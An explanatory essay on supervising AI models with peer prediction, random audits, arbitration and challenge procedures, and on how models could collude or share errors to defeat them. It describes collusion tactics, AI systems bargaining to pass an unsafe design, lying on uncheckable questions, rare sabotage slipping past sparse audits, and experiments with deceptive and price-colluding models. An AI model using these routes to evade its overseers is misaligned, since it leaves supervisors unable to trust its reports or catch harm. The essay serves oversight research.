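Gao and colleagues prove that a better scoring formula can't solve the problem. Their theorems cover mechanisms that use only the parties' reports, don't require knowledge of how the parties' signals are distributed, and work for any number of parties from three upwards. No such mechanism can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward.

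Suppose the mechanism could get the parties to report either of two kinds of evidence. Reports based on one kind earn every party at least as much reward as reports based on the other, and earn some party more. If the supervisor wants the lower-reward kind and the parties can see both, they do better to report the higher-reward kind, and the mechanism can't distinguish the two. If no two kinds of evidence differ in this way, honesty has no advantage over reporting a signal that takes little effort to obtain.

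The problem is worse when honest work takes effort. Suppose 90% of programs look tidy, and a model's quick impression of tidiness is right 80% of the time. Reports about tidiness then have the same statistics as careful reports about safety, so any mechanism that uses only reports rewards both equally, and the models can skip looking for faults. Even a supervisor who knew all the probabilities could not tell the two kinds of report apart from the reports alone. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest comparing some reports with trusted ones, which brings back human checking.

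### What colluders can do in the other procedures

Zero-sum stakes protect against models that collude to get more reward, but not against models that share an aim. In the odds game, one model gains only what the other loses, so no agreement can make both better off. Suppose A names 100% for the statement that a program is safe, when the true probability is 20%. B can gain 0.8 on average by selling the ticket. But if the two models pool their rewards, or both want the program to pass, B may buy the ticket instead and lose an average of 0.8 to A.

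The cryptographic form of cut-and-choose gives no protection if the party that opens the copies colludes with the party that made them. A second model that knows which of 100 copies is bad can leave that one closed. The supervisor can prevent this by choosing at random which copies to open and checking them independently.

Final-offer arbitration also gives the models opposed stakes. If they settle on a figure that is too low, the model that wanted a high one has a reason to call the reviewer. But they can trade favours across programs. Suppose a hearing would produce an average of 40 faults for each of two programs, and the supervisor deducts 5 from each model for every hearing. The models could settle on 10 faults for one program and 70 for the other. Each model would do as well overall as if both figures were 40, and would avoid the 10 in deductions from two hearings. The reviewer would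 see neither program, whatever the true numbers were. The trade depends on trust if one model has to give way first. Two models that both wanted a low figure could agree on one without a trade.

Challenge procedures are harder to defeat because the judge can establish who is right about the disputed step. In the mechanism by Kong, Peikert and colleagues, Alice and Bob each gain 12 by inventing a result together, but either can gain 14 by exposing the other, so the collusion breaks down if they meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, a betrayal may end the collusion and leave each with only the 2 per round that honest work brings. Each then expects to gain more by continuing to collude whenever the chance of another round is above one in six.

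The supervisor can make betrayal more tempting by raising the winner's reward. If the reward rose from 24 to 112, collusion would last only if the chance of another round were above 90%. Changing partners often would also make collusion harder to sustain. A larger group helps too, because a single honest member can expose everyone else by running the program, though one honest member can't overrule the rest in a majority vote.

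With coupled rewards, the effect of collusion depends on the agents' biases. In the earlier example, agents with biases of −1 and 1 end up 0.1 on either side of the truth when they act separately. If they maximised their combined payoff, they would be about 0.05 on either side, because their biases average to zero. Two agents with the same bias agree on the wrong action even without colluding.

### When people coordinated and when they didn't

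*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Groups of people played a repeated game in real time, and the researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from a series of reports. The players coordinated on uninformative equilibria, and they didn't move towards honesty even in versions where some uninformative equilibria were missing or unattractive. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest, so the mechanism appears to have made players less honest.

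*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, by Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), gives two reasons for caution about this result. The players only had to report a signal they had been shown, which took little effort, so a flat payment gave them no reason to report anything else. They also saw only the payoffs, and nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real survey organiser would encourage people to answer truthfully.

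Gao and colleagues list three other experiments in which people reported honestly, including a survey of researchers about questionable research practices. People who fill in a survey once have little chance to learn what others are doing, whereas players in a repeated game can adjust to one another. Training an AI model is more like the repeated game, because the model answers many questions and its behaviour shifts towards whatever was rewarded more.

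Shnayder and colleagues also describe simulations in which strategies that earn higher rewards become more common. Honesty was considerably more stable under mechanisms that reward it more than other strategies. This supports making honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward, although reporting a low-effort signal could presumably spread in the same way if it earned even more.

### When half the models are deceptive

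Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several language models deceive at once. They told one, two or three of four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then scored the answers with experts of different sizes.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model among the four scored worse than the honest ones. When at least two were deceptive, deception scored better than honesty, so training the models on these scores would have rewarded them for lying.

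An expert with 360 million parameters, about 22 times smaller than the participants, did better. Honest models still outscored deceptive ones when half of the group was deceptive. With three deceptive models, the results varied. The researchers also calculated how a model's score would change if it alone switched to deception. With the small expert, switching lowered the score on average in every group, even when most of the other models were deceptive.

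The deceptive models followed separate instructions and didn't plan their answers together. They were copies of the same model, so their lies may have resembled one another, but they weren't trying to find the highest-scoring lie. Models that coordinated deliberately might find lies that score higher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a party that deceives alone, and they call protection against collusion a challenging problem for further research.

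### Paying for near-agreement

Colluders often agree more than honest reporters would, so a supervisor can reduce the reward for perfect agreement. Jurca and Faltings develop this idea for online reviews, using the example of a plumber. Suppose 80% of plumbers are good, and that good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Under a simple rule, two customers each receive $1.54 if both say "good" and $2.62 if both say "bad". Honest customers earn about $1.40 each on average, but two who always say "bad" each earn $2.62 every time.

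With four customers, the rule can reward near-agreement instead. A customer is paid only if exactly two of the other three give the same report as they do. Even a good plumber sometimes does bad work, so honest customers will sometimes split three to one, but customers who always give the same report never will. Jurca and Faltings's formula sets the payments at about $12.36 for "bad" and $6.29 for "good". Honest customers then average about $1.82, while a unanimous group earns next to nothing.

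The four customers could still collude by splitting three to one. If three say "bad" and one says "good", the three earn $12.36 each. Jurca and Faltings add a tiny payment for unanimous reports, which gives the odd one out a reason to join the others and break up the arrangement. But if the customers took turns being the odd one out, they would average $9.27 each, about five times as much as honest customers. No payment rule can prevent collusion if everyone takes part and shares the proceeds.

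The method also needs at least four parties, so it can't protect a supervisor with only two models. Even with four or more, some dishonest equilibrium always remains if the parties can coordinate their strategies before they see any evidence. The payments can only make that equilibrium less attractive than honesty.

The supervisor can do more if some parties refuse to collude, even without knowing which ones. Jurca and Faltings show that payments can often make honesty a colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report, but never when more than half of the parties collude, because a majority can always choose its reports to offset the honest ones. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, this protection cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the parties colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above a third.

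A different payment rule can even discourage lying by someone who controls all the reports but one. It scores that person's reports as a forecast of the remaining honest report. But the payments may have to be very large, and the supervisor must know the prior to calculate them.

### Larger groups and better-paid honesty

Having more parties can make collusion less rewarding. Kong and Schoenebeck propose a mechanism that splits the parties into two groups and deducts each group's rewards from the other's, so the parties can't all gain at once. It also adds a bonus that depends on how much other parties with different answers disagree in their predictions. No party can influence its own bonus, so the bonus doesn't change any party's incentives, but it means that honest reporting earns more reward than most forms of coordination.

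Small groups can still exploit the bonus. Suppose there are three possible answers and three parties, and each party always gives a different answer from the other two. If each also predicts that the other two answers are equally likely, no party gains by changing strategy, and their predictions differ more than honest ones would.

The possible advantage over honesty shrinks slowly towards zero as the group grows. For yes/no questions, the paper's formula guarantees that the advantage is at most 0.1, on a bonus of at most 1, once there are 12,800 parties. This is an upper limit, so smaller groups may do well enough in practice. Swapping all the answers still earns as much as honesty in a group of any size. The analysis also assumes that the parties have no easily obtained signal to share.

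Kong and colleagues show that a supervisor who knows the prior can generally give honesty a strictly higher reward than any other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the mechanism. This works for yes/no evidence if the two findings are not equally common, since otherwise swapping them would leave the statistics unchanged. The supervisor could meet this condition in the program example, where models find signs of a fault 26% of the time.

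The proof again assumes that each party has only one kind of evidence. If quick impressions of a program's tidiness had the same statistics as careful findings about its safety, models could report the impressions and earn the same high reward for less work. Giving the highest reward for honesty also does not deter models that would give up some reward to get an unsafe program approved.

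## Whether AI models would collude or make the same mistakes

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that a supervisor can make collusion between AI models fail by choosing and combining the models carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate anyway. Both have in mind systems far more capable than people, but there is some experimental evidence about existing models. Models can also agree on a falsehood without coordinating, because they learned the same mistake.

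### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the common assumption that AIs would all be on one side in a future conflict with humanity. He lists six conditions that help AIs collude and six that disrupt collusion, and he repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The last column of the table applies these conditions to two rival models.

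| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Two rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Many parties | Only two parties |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Either can expose the other, if someone can check the claim |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Depends on which models the supervisor picks |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | The supervisor can block direct messages |
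| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, little visibility | Training repeats the game, but the supervisor can hide past moves |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Parties lack such knowledge | Capable models may work out the set-up |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose conditions that disrupt collusion. Several different models produce better proposals than one, and varied critics find more faults. Using a fixed model with no memory of earlier cases gives more stable results and makes each answer a one-off decision.

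Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of exposing a deception. The deception goes unexposed 81% of the time with two critics, 12% with 20, and only 0.5% with 50. But this assumes that the critics decide independently. If all 50 are copies of one model, and that model has a 10% chance of being the kind that exposes deceptions, the deception still goes unexposed 90% of the time. The argument is much stronger for large, varied groups than for two models that interact repeatedly in training.

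### Yudkowsky's case that capable systems would cooperate

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. He writes, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent".

In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI to design molecular machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the checker wants paper clips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both do better than if the design fails. Yudkowsky says verifying it would take more than human-level intelligence. For the same reason, he expects 20 superintelligent systems with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with people, who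 can't reason reliably about the systems' code.

The example works because the two systems' goals are different rather than exactly opposed. Each would do better with half the universe than with none of it. Zero-sum rewards wouldn't prevent a deal to split it, because the systems care about something besides their rewards.

*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that such systems would ally against people even if they couldn't inspect each other's code. Drexler has replied to general arguments of this kind that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". His position requires only that some workable arrangement prevents collusion, so showing that a particular arrangement fails doesn't refute it.

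Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about what advanced AI will be like. Yudkowsky has in mind agents with lasting goals, which would have a reason to bargain with each other for a share of the universe. Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks. A system with no goal beyond the current question would have no use for such a share.

### What programs can achieve by reading each other

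Part of the theory behind Yudkowsky's argument comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). In the paper's setup, players submit computer programs that choose moves for them, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. Tennenholtz shows that this can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

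The mechanism by Kong, Peikert and colleagues puts Alice and Bob in such a dilemma. They can do the computation honestly or submit the same invented result. The first number in each cell is Alice's gain.

| | Bob does the work | Bob invents a result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does the work | 2, 2 | 14, 0 |
| Alice invents a result | 0, 14 | 12, 12 |

Collusion between Alice and Bob normally breaks down if they meet only once. But suppose each submits a program that can check whether the other's program is identical. If it is, the program cooperates in inventing a result, and otherwise it does the work. When both submit this program, each gains 12. If Bob submits any other program, Alice's program does the work and Bob gains at most 2. The same holds for Alice, so neither gains by changing programs alone, and collusion is an equilibrium even in a single meeting.

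Tennenholtz proves a general version of this result. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Here, that amount is 2. Honest work also gives each player at least that much, so readable programs make collusion possible but not inevitable.

The result holds only if the players write their programs in a shared language, each program can read the other's full text, each program finishes running, and each player is bound by their program's decision. Comparing texts is also fragile, because a single extra space in one program would prevent cooperation.

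Later work relaxes this last requirement. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues use mathematical logic to design programs that can cooperate without being identical. Programs could also simulate each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) proves that simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

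Nobody can yet prove how a language model will behave in general from the billions of numbers that make it up, so current models are far from meeting these requirements. Two copies of the same model might come closer without reading anything, because each has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does. UK AISI warns that future models may be able to share some of their code or reasoning, which would make their commitments more credible. It adds that models might coordinate on different things than people would, making their collusion harder to detect.

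### What language models have done together

Language models can compete less aggressively without agreeing to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it to cooperate or mention that its competitor was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

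The firms faced a dilemma similar to Alice and Bob's. In the researchers' model, each unit cost the firms 1, and firms competing in a single period would charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. If both charged the monopoly price of about 1.92, they would earn about 34 each. But either could then earn about 41 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions across 42 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set produced profits close to a monopoly's. The other, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, led to lower prices than the first.

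The agents' notes help explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, this caused the agent to set substantially higher prices. The researchers also found similar pricing with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

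This shows that a conflict of interest doesn't guarantee competition, even when the parties can't talk. But the agents met repeatedly and saw each other's prices, which is one of Drexler's conditions for collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models that remembered past rounds divided several markets between them without communicating directly. A supervisor could make retaliation, and therefore this kind of restraint, much harder by hiding past moves.

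#### When nobody takes responsibility

Models may also fail to correct each other when they have nothing to gain from staying silent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, all running the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

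With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower on safety.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close these gaps, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat didn't reliably help either. In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification.

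These agents shared a goal, so the experiment isn't evidence about collusion between rivals. But it shows that a supervisor can't assume a second model will correct a fault just because the model is able to. Opposed roles might help with this problem, because a model rewarded for finding faults has a reason not to leave them to someone else.

### The same mistake without any agreement

Models that never coordinate may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards.

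| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' estimates imply that the rate rises from about 60% for two models of average accuracy to about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, it rises by about 5 percentage points for the same difference in accuracy. Models from the same company also shared more errors, but this didn't explain the effect of accuracy.

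Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, among 130 models, that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Shared errors also affect how a model judges other models' answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

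Some of the apparent rise in shared errors could come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, two very accurate models may both choose the true answer, and researchers will count this as a shared mistake. The models in both studies are also much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, which may share errors at different rates.

#### How shared errors limit what agreement can prove

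Suppose two models give the same wrong answer to a fraction s of all questions. They can both be right on at most the remaining 1 − s, so a matching answer is correct with probability at most 1 − s.

One pair in the Helm data, from Google and the company Writer, shows how low this limit can be. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Even if both were right on every other question, only about 78% of their matching answers would be correct. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

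Adding more models doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a shared misconception makes every model wrong on 5% of yes/no questions. On the other questions, each model is right 90% of the time, independently of the other models. The table compares these models with ones that are right 90% of the time on all questions and share no misconception.

| Number of models, all giving the same answer | Chance the answer is right without the misconception | Chance the answer is right with it |
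|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 86.9% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 69.8% |

If the models share the misconception, their unanimous agreement eventually becomes less reliable as the group grows. Twenty models whose errors are otherwise independent all give the right answer only 12% of the time, but they always agree on the wrong answer when the misconception applies. A majority vote would avoid this decline, but it still couldn't be right more than 95% of the time.

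Opposed interests don't correct mistakes that both models make, just as coupled rewards don't remove a bias that both agents share. A model rewarded for exposing its rival's false answers can do so only if it can detect that they are false.

### What "independent" models would have to be

Drexler's remedy for collusion, making the models different, should also reduce shared errors. But the leaderboard results suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough. Drexler means deliberate differences in what the models learn, know and do. However, a model trained on less material may make more mistakes, as well as different ones.

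The definition of independence that UK AISI lists as an open question can't simply be complete independence, because two models whose answers had nothing in common couldn't check each other. Peer prediction works best as evidence when the truth is the only thing that connects the two models' reports. Statisticians call this conditional independence. For reports a and b, it means that

P(a, b | truth) = P(a | truth) × P(b | truth).

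If two models' errors are independent, one model's report gives no further information about the other's once the truth is known. Two such models, each 80% accurate, still agree on 68% of yes/no questions.

Other procedures need a different kind of independence. In the version of final-offer arbitration where the offers reveal the truth, both models should know exactly the same facts, but each must pursue its own interest. They must choose their offers separately, which conditional independence doesn't guarantee.

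The easiest precautions don't rule out collusion or shared mistakes. The pricing agents couldn't communicate, but they still kept prices high. The Google and Writer models came from different companies but made almost identical mistakes. Two copies of one model on separate computers may have no contact and still share every misconception.

A supervisor can directly measure how often two models make the same mistake only on questions with known answers, and the rate may differ on the questions that matter most. If the models make the same mistake on 2% of exam questions but 20% of unsolved research questions, a supervisor who relied on the exam would think their agreement on the research questions could be up to 98% reliable, when the limit was actually 80%.

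## How much human checking has to remain

The supervisor can use questions with known answers to measure how often two models share a mistake, and could also use them to reward each model directly, without a rival. Gao and colleagues compared this option with peer prediction in the same paper that showed parties can coordinate on easily seen features unrelated to the truth.

Under their rule, a trusted reviewer evaluates a few items chosen at random. Each party's reward on those items depends on how well its report agrees with the reviewer's, and on the rest it gets a flat sum whatever it reports. If checks are frequent enough, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each party's best strategy whatever the others do. Parties also can't raise their rewards by coordinating, because no party's report affects another's reward.

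### A flat sum against a peer score

In the program example, 90% of programs are safe and each model is right 80% of the time. Suppose the trusted reviewer is no more accurate than the models, and that a model loses 1 point for looking for faults, perhaps because the supervisor deducts it for computing time. When there is a check, the supervisor scores each model against the reviewer's reports, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's score multiplied by 100. Otherwise, each model gets either a peer score calculated in the same way or a flat 10 points. The table shows the average reward after any deduction.

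| What all the models do | Checked | Unchecked, peer score | Unchecked, flat sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for faults and report their evidence | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Answer by counting lines | 0 | 50 | 10 |

With the flat sum, careful work raises a model's score by 5.5 points when the supervisor checks the answer and lowers it by 1 point otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the supervisor checks more than about 15% of the answers. With the peer score, honest models average 5.5 points, but models that count lines get 50 whenever nobody checks. Honest models score higher on average only if the supervisor checks at least 89% of the answers.

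Larger rewards widen the difference. If the supervisor multiplies all the scores by ten, the flat-sum rule requires checks on only 1.5% of answers, while the peer score still requires checks on 87%, because the reward for counting lines has grown too. Reducing only the peer score to a tenth of its original size would lower that share to 49%, and reducing it to zero would turn it into a flat payment.

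Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies to any peer-prediction scheme where, if there were no checks and careful work took no effort, some equilibrium without careful work would pay every party more than honesty. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium in such a scheme takes at least as many checks as making honesty dominant under the flat-sum rule. They show that many schemes, including those by Dasgupta and Ghosh and by Shnayder and colleagues, meet this condition when the parties share a suitable signal that takes little effort to observe. The result doesn't cover schemes that require the supervisor to know the prior, such as the one by Miller and colleagues.

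Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) that a peer score has to draw each party away from whatever the group is doing, whereas a human check only has to motivate one party at a time. But a supervisor who accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several can use peer prediction without any checks.

### Checking some answers more than others

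The way the supervisor scores a checked answer also matters. Suppose a model earns 100 points if its answer matches the reviewer's and nothing if it doesn't. In the program example, a model that always answers "yes" matches the reviewer 74% of the time, compared with 68% for an honest one, so the honest model would earn fewer points on average even if the supervisor checked every answer.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) solves this by making the chance of a check depend on the answer. An answer can earn a reward only if it is checked. Under the paper's conditions, checking about 8% of "yes" answers and 23% of "no" answers is enough in the example, or 12% of answers overall. Checking "no" answers more often compensates for their matching the reviewer's verdict less often. When several parties evaluate the same item, the scheme that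 needs the fewest checks sometimes does not apply the reviewer's verdict to some of them, even though it is already available.

### Random checks in a classroom

Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Mechanical TA*, describe three years of using such checks in a university course where about 70 students wrote short weekly essays and graded one another's. At first, teaching assistants checked all of a student's grading. Once students graded well enough, they became independent and got full marks for their grading unless an assistant checked it. The assistants checked random essays. They also checked every essay with a high grade, because students might otherwise give everyone high grades to save work.

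In the first year, the assistants let many unreliable graders work independently too early and had to reverse the decision. In the third year, students practised on essays whose correct grades the assistants had already agreed on. By the end of that course, every student was grading independently, and only one had ever lost that status. This shows that the system can work, but the course had no comparison group that used peer prediction.

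A later version of the software can also reward students for agreeing with their classmates, but this option is off by default because it increases the number of checks needed (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021, *Mechanical TA 2*). *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports on four courses with 118 to 194 students and 11 assignments each, or roughly 1,300 to 2,100 essays per course if every student submitted every assignment. Assistants still checked between 474 and 934 essays per course.

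### The arithmetic of deterrence

A model may gain more from lying than just saved effort. Checks deter a lie only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI training. In that paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behaviour more frequent, so the argument doesn't require the model to reason about rewards.

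In their model, a "solver" answers questions and gains G from a persuasive wrong answer. A judge examines the answer with probability p, and an unfavourable verdict costs the solver L. If the judge faults wrong answers with probability t and right ones with probability f, and the solver knows which answers are wrong, honesty pays when

p(t − f)L > G.

Suppose a model's gain from giving a wrong answer instead of a right one, G, is 0.5, and the penalty when the judge faults its answer, L, is 10. With a perfect judge, checking just over 5% of answers is enough to make wrong answers unprofitable. If the judge catches only half of the wrong answers and faults 10% of the right ones, the checking rate must exceed 12.5%. If the judge faults right and wrong answers equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter wrong answers.

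#### Keeping the auditor at work

The supervisor could save more human time by having a second model, the auditor, decide which answers to examine. But the auditor also responds to rewards. Suppose it gains 10 for exposing a wrong answer and loses 1 for each audit. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 10% of answers are wrong. With a perfect judge, in the only equilibrium, the solver gives wrong answers 10% of the time and the auditor examines 5% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the rate of audits but leaves the share of wrong answers at 10%. The supervisor can avoid this problem by fixing the rate of checks in advance.

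Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task, and the auditor wrote a test to expose a fault or declined. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time partway through training.

The researchers then had a controller choose among eight sets of rewards after each round of training, based on the pair's results so far. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of programming problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. The solver submitted fewer wrong programs partly because it declined tasks it would probably have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt them, it failed 86% in the first set and 99% in the second.

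Each result comes from a single training run, and automatic tests checked whether every program was correct. The experiment therefore shows that changing the rewards can keep an auditor working, but it doesn't show how few verified answers would be enough.

For questions without automatic tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The draw happens after both models have acted, and neither sees it. If the judge finds a fault the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

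Even this can fail if the auditor chooses badly which answers to flag. Suppose it flags every right answer and no wrong ones, and the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers. With the fallible judge from the example, the solver is penalized for 2.5% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so the penalty encourages lying.

### What audits cannot deter

Audits deter lies only on questions that someone can check. A reviewer who finds only 40 of a program's 70 faults would penalize a model for honestly reporting 70. The theory is incomplete even for audits without such a consistent error. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several settings but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

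The model must also be unable to tell which questions the supervisor might check. Suppose reviewers can settle 30% of questions and check a tenth of those. They check 3% of all questions, but a model that recognises the 70% they can't settle can lie about those without risk. Wright and colleagues planned to mix essays with known grades into students' ordinary work without identifying them. A supervisor could likewise give AI models some questions with known answers, but these would have to be as hard as the others, and the models must not have seen the answers in training. Honesty learned on checkable questions may carry over to the rest, but the deterrence calculation gives no reason to expect this.

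Some acts are too harmful to leave to deterrence. If the supervisor checks 1% of programs, a model that sabotages only one has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and a penalty afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Training also can't penalize an act that never occurs during training, so a model could behave well throughout and still take a rare opportunity to cause harm later. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping other safeguards, such as containment and limits on a model's permissions.

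### When nobody has a trusted answer

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted reports on some items are "virtually always possible, albeit costly". This is reasonable for student essays, which an assistant can grade given enough time. Qiu and colleagues instead assume that strong supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks. If nobody can tell whether a proof is correct, the supervisor has nothing to compare the models' answers with, however few checks the method requires.

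The weak expert model has less to do under this method than it would if it were checking answers, because it supplies probabilities and never has to decide which answer is right. The method also takes little computing. Scoring about 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics chip, though having a model grade the answers directly takes 10 to 30.

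This is a strong reason to use peer prediction where checking is impossible. But the proof that honesty is the highest-reward equilibrium assumes each model has only one private signal, its own answer, so signals that take little effort to obtain remain a weakness. People also still have to supply some known answers at the start to choose the expert.

The table compares what the main procedures require from people.

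| Procedure | What people have to supply | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task peer prediction | Nothing about the answers, only a set of similar questions | Never |
| Peer prediction with a weak expert | Known answers for choosing the expert | Before use |
| Peer prediction on a single question | The prior and the parties' accuracy | For each kind of question |
| Coupled rewards | How the models' biases are related | For each pair of models |
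| Challenge procedures | A verdict on one small step | For each dispute |
| Final-offer arbitration | An estimate of the whole answer that is right on average | For each dispute |
| Opening committed copies | A reliable check of a copy | For each opened copy |
| Flat sum with random checks | A verified answer | For a random share of questions |
| Naming the odds | A later outcome that settles the bet | For each bet |

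A supervisor can also use agreement to decide which answers people check, instead of rewarding agreement. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown's assistants concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades or large differences between graders. In the program example, two honest models disagree about 32% of programs. Reviewing all of those would cover every case where exactly one model is wrong, but miss the 4% where both are wrong. It would also encourage the models to agree so as to avoid review. The supervisor would therefore have to check some of the agreed answers at random, often enough that the models gain nothing by lying.
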